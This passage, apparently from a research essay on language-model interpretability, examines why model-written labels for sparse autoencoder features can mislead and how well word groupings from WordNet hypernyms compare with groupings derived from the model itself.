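The labels can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. One label described web development instructions, but the feature responded to the programming language Dart. Another described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In both cases, new texts that matched the label did not activate the feature.

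High scores don't rule this out. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features that never responded to new text written to match their labels, even though the labels scored over 0.9. The layout of the new text may explain three of these failures. *FADE* (2025) therefore combines four measures, including how reliably the feature responds to the described concept and whether it also responds to other things.

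The scoring can also be faulty. In one common test, a model sees texts with marked tokens and judges whether the marks fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the false examples had more marks than the true ones, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the false examples, was right 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that read the labels.

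Chen then removed such clues for 49 features and used one scoring model to predict the features' activity in ordinary text. The predictions' average correlation with the true activity was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels contain information, but much less than the usual scores suggest. Comparing real and shuffled labels takes little effort, and this control would work equally well for named groups of words.

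A label can also be accurate for only some texts. Karne tested features of Gemma-3-27B whose labels described a meaning and that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The features failed to respond to the same meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. They failed more often when the Serbian was written in Cyrillic than in Latin script, though the words were identical. The fourfold ratio is an upper bound, because the reworded English was close to the sentences used to select the features. Even so, a label such as "animals" may describe a feature's behaviour well in English but badly in other languages.

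One option is to ask several models for labels and keep those they agree on. *DECODE* (2026) builds a diagnostic tool around such agreement. But models can make the same mistakes, as they did when they agreed with one another more than with lexicographers about word senses.

### What a taxonomy still offers

| Method | How it groups | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet hypernyms | Editors' is-a links | A sense for each word | Misses topics, names and roles |
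| Word counts | Similar neighbours in text | A large text collection | Describes the texts, not the model |
| Unembedding vectors | Similar output vectors | The model's weights | Mixes meaning, grammar and spelling |
| Middle-layer vectors | Similar internal states | Many runs of the model | Depends on the texts and the layer |
| Sparse autoencoders | Shared active features | Costly extra training | Misses rare features and splits categories |
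| Model-written labels | A description of examples | Another model and fresh test texts | Sounds plausible when wrong |

The alternatives follow the model or its training text more closely, but each creates its groups from data. WordNet's categories exist before the researcher sees any predictions. If the researcher also fixes the cut and the sense rule in advance, this makes it harder to choose, even unintentionally, the groups that give the most interesting result. Zhang and colleagues used WordNet for a similar reason, because its families are independent of the autoencoders they were testing.

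WordNet's categories are also the same for every model, so a researcher can compare the total for "animal" in GPT-2 and Llama, while a cluster in one has no exact counterpart in the other. Because WordNet's definitions are public, a reader can find out why "leash" is missing from "animal" and object to the omission, but cluster 1952 has no definition to look up.

### Naming the model's clusters with hypernyms

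A hybrid method uses the model to form the groups and WordNet to name them. For each cluster, it picks a specific hypernym that covers most of the words, much as the program that labelled the two clusters for "mouse" did. The names then have public definitions, and the groups can include words that WordNet lacks. The method works best when a cluster is close to a category, but few of the clusters in BERT were.

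The main risk is a label that fits only part of the cluster. For "bee", "bees", "honey" and "hone", the most specific hypernym that covers both the insect and the food is "physical entity", which is too broad to be useful. A program that needs to cover only half the tokens might choose "insect". After "She sweetened her tea with", the model might assign a probability of 0.40 to "honey" and almost none to "bee", and the table would show a total of 0.40 for insects.

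Counting how many members fit the label isn't enough to prevent this. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which grouped words in context by a model's behaviour, checked 30 random examples from each of twelve labelled clusters, and in eleven clusters at least 75 per cent fitted the label. This check is worth copying, but a label that fits 75 per cent of a cluster's members could still cover none of the cluster's probability in a particular text. The table should also give the share of the cluster's probability that the label covers in that text. For the tea, that share would be close to zero, and the researcher would know to print "honey" instead.

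The two methods can also be combined the other way round. Grandien and colleagues suggest fixing the upper levels of a hierarchy and discovering the lower ones from the model. For predicted words, the top headings could be WordNet's "animal", "food" and "person", and clustering the model's vectors could divide the words under each. The totals for the top headings would stay comparable across models, and a poor cluster could mislead only about the divisions within a heading. Topics that cross the headings, such as tennis, would still need a separate grouping.
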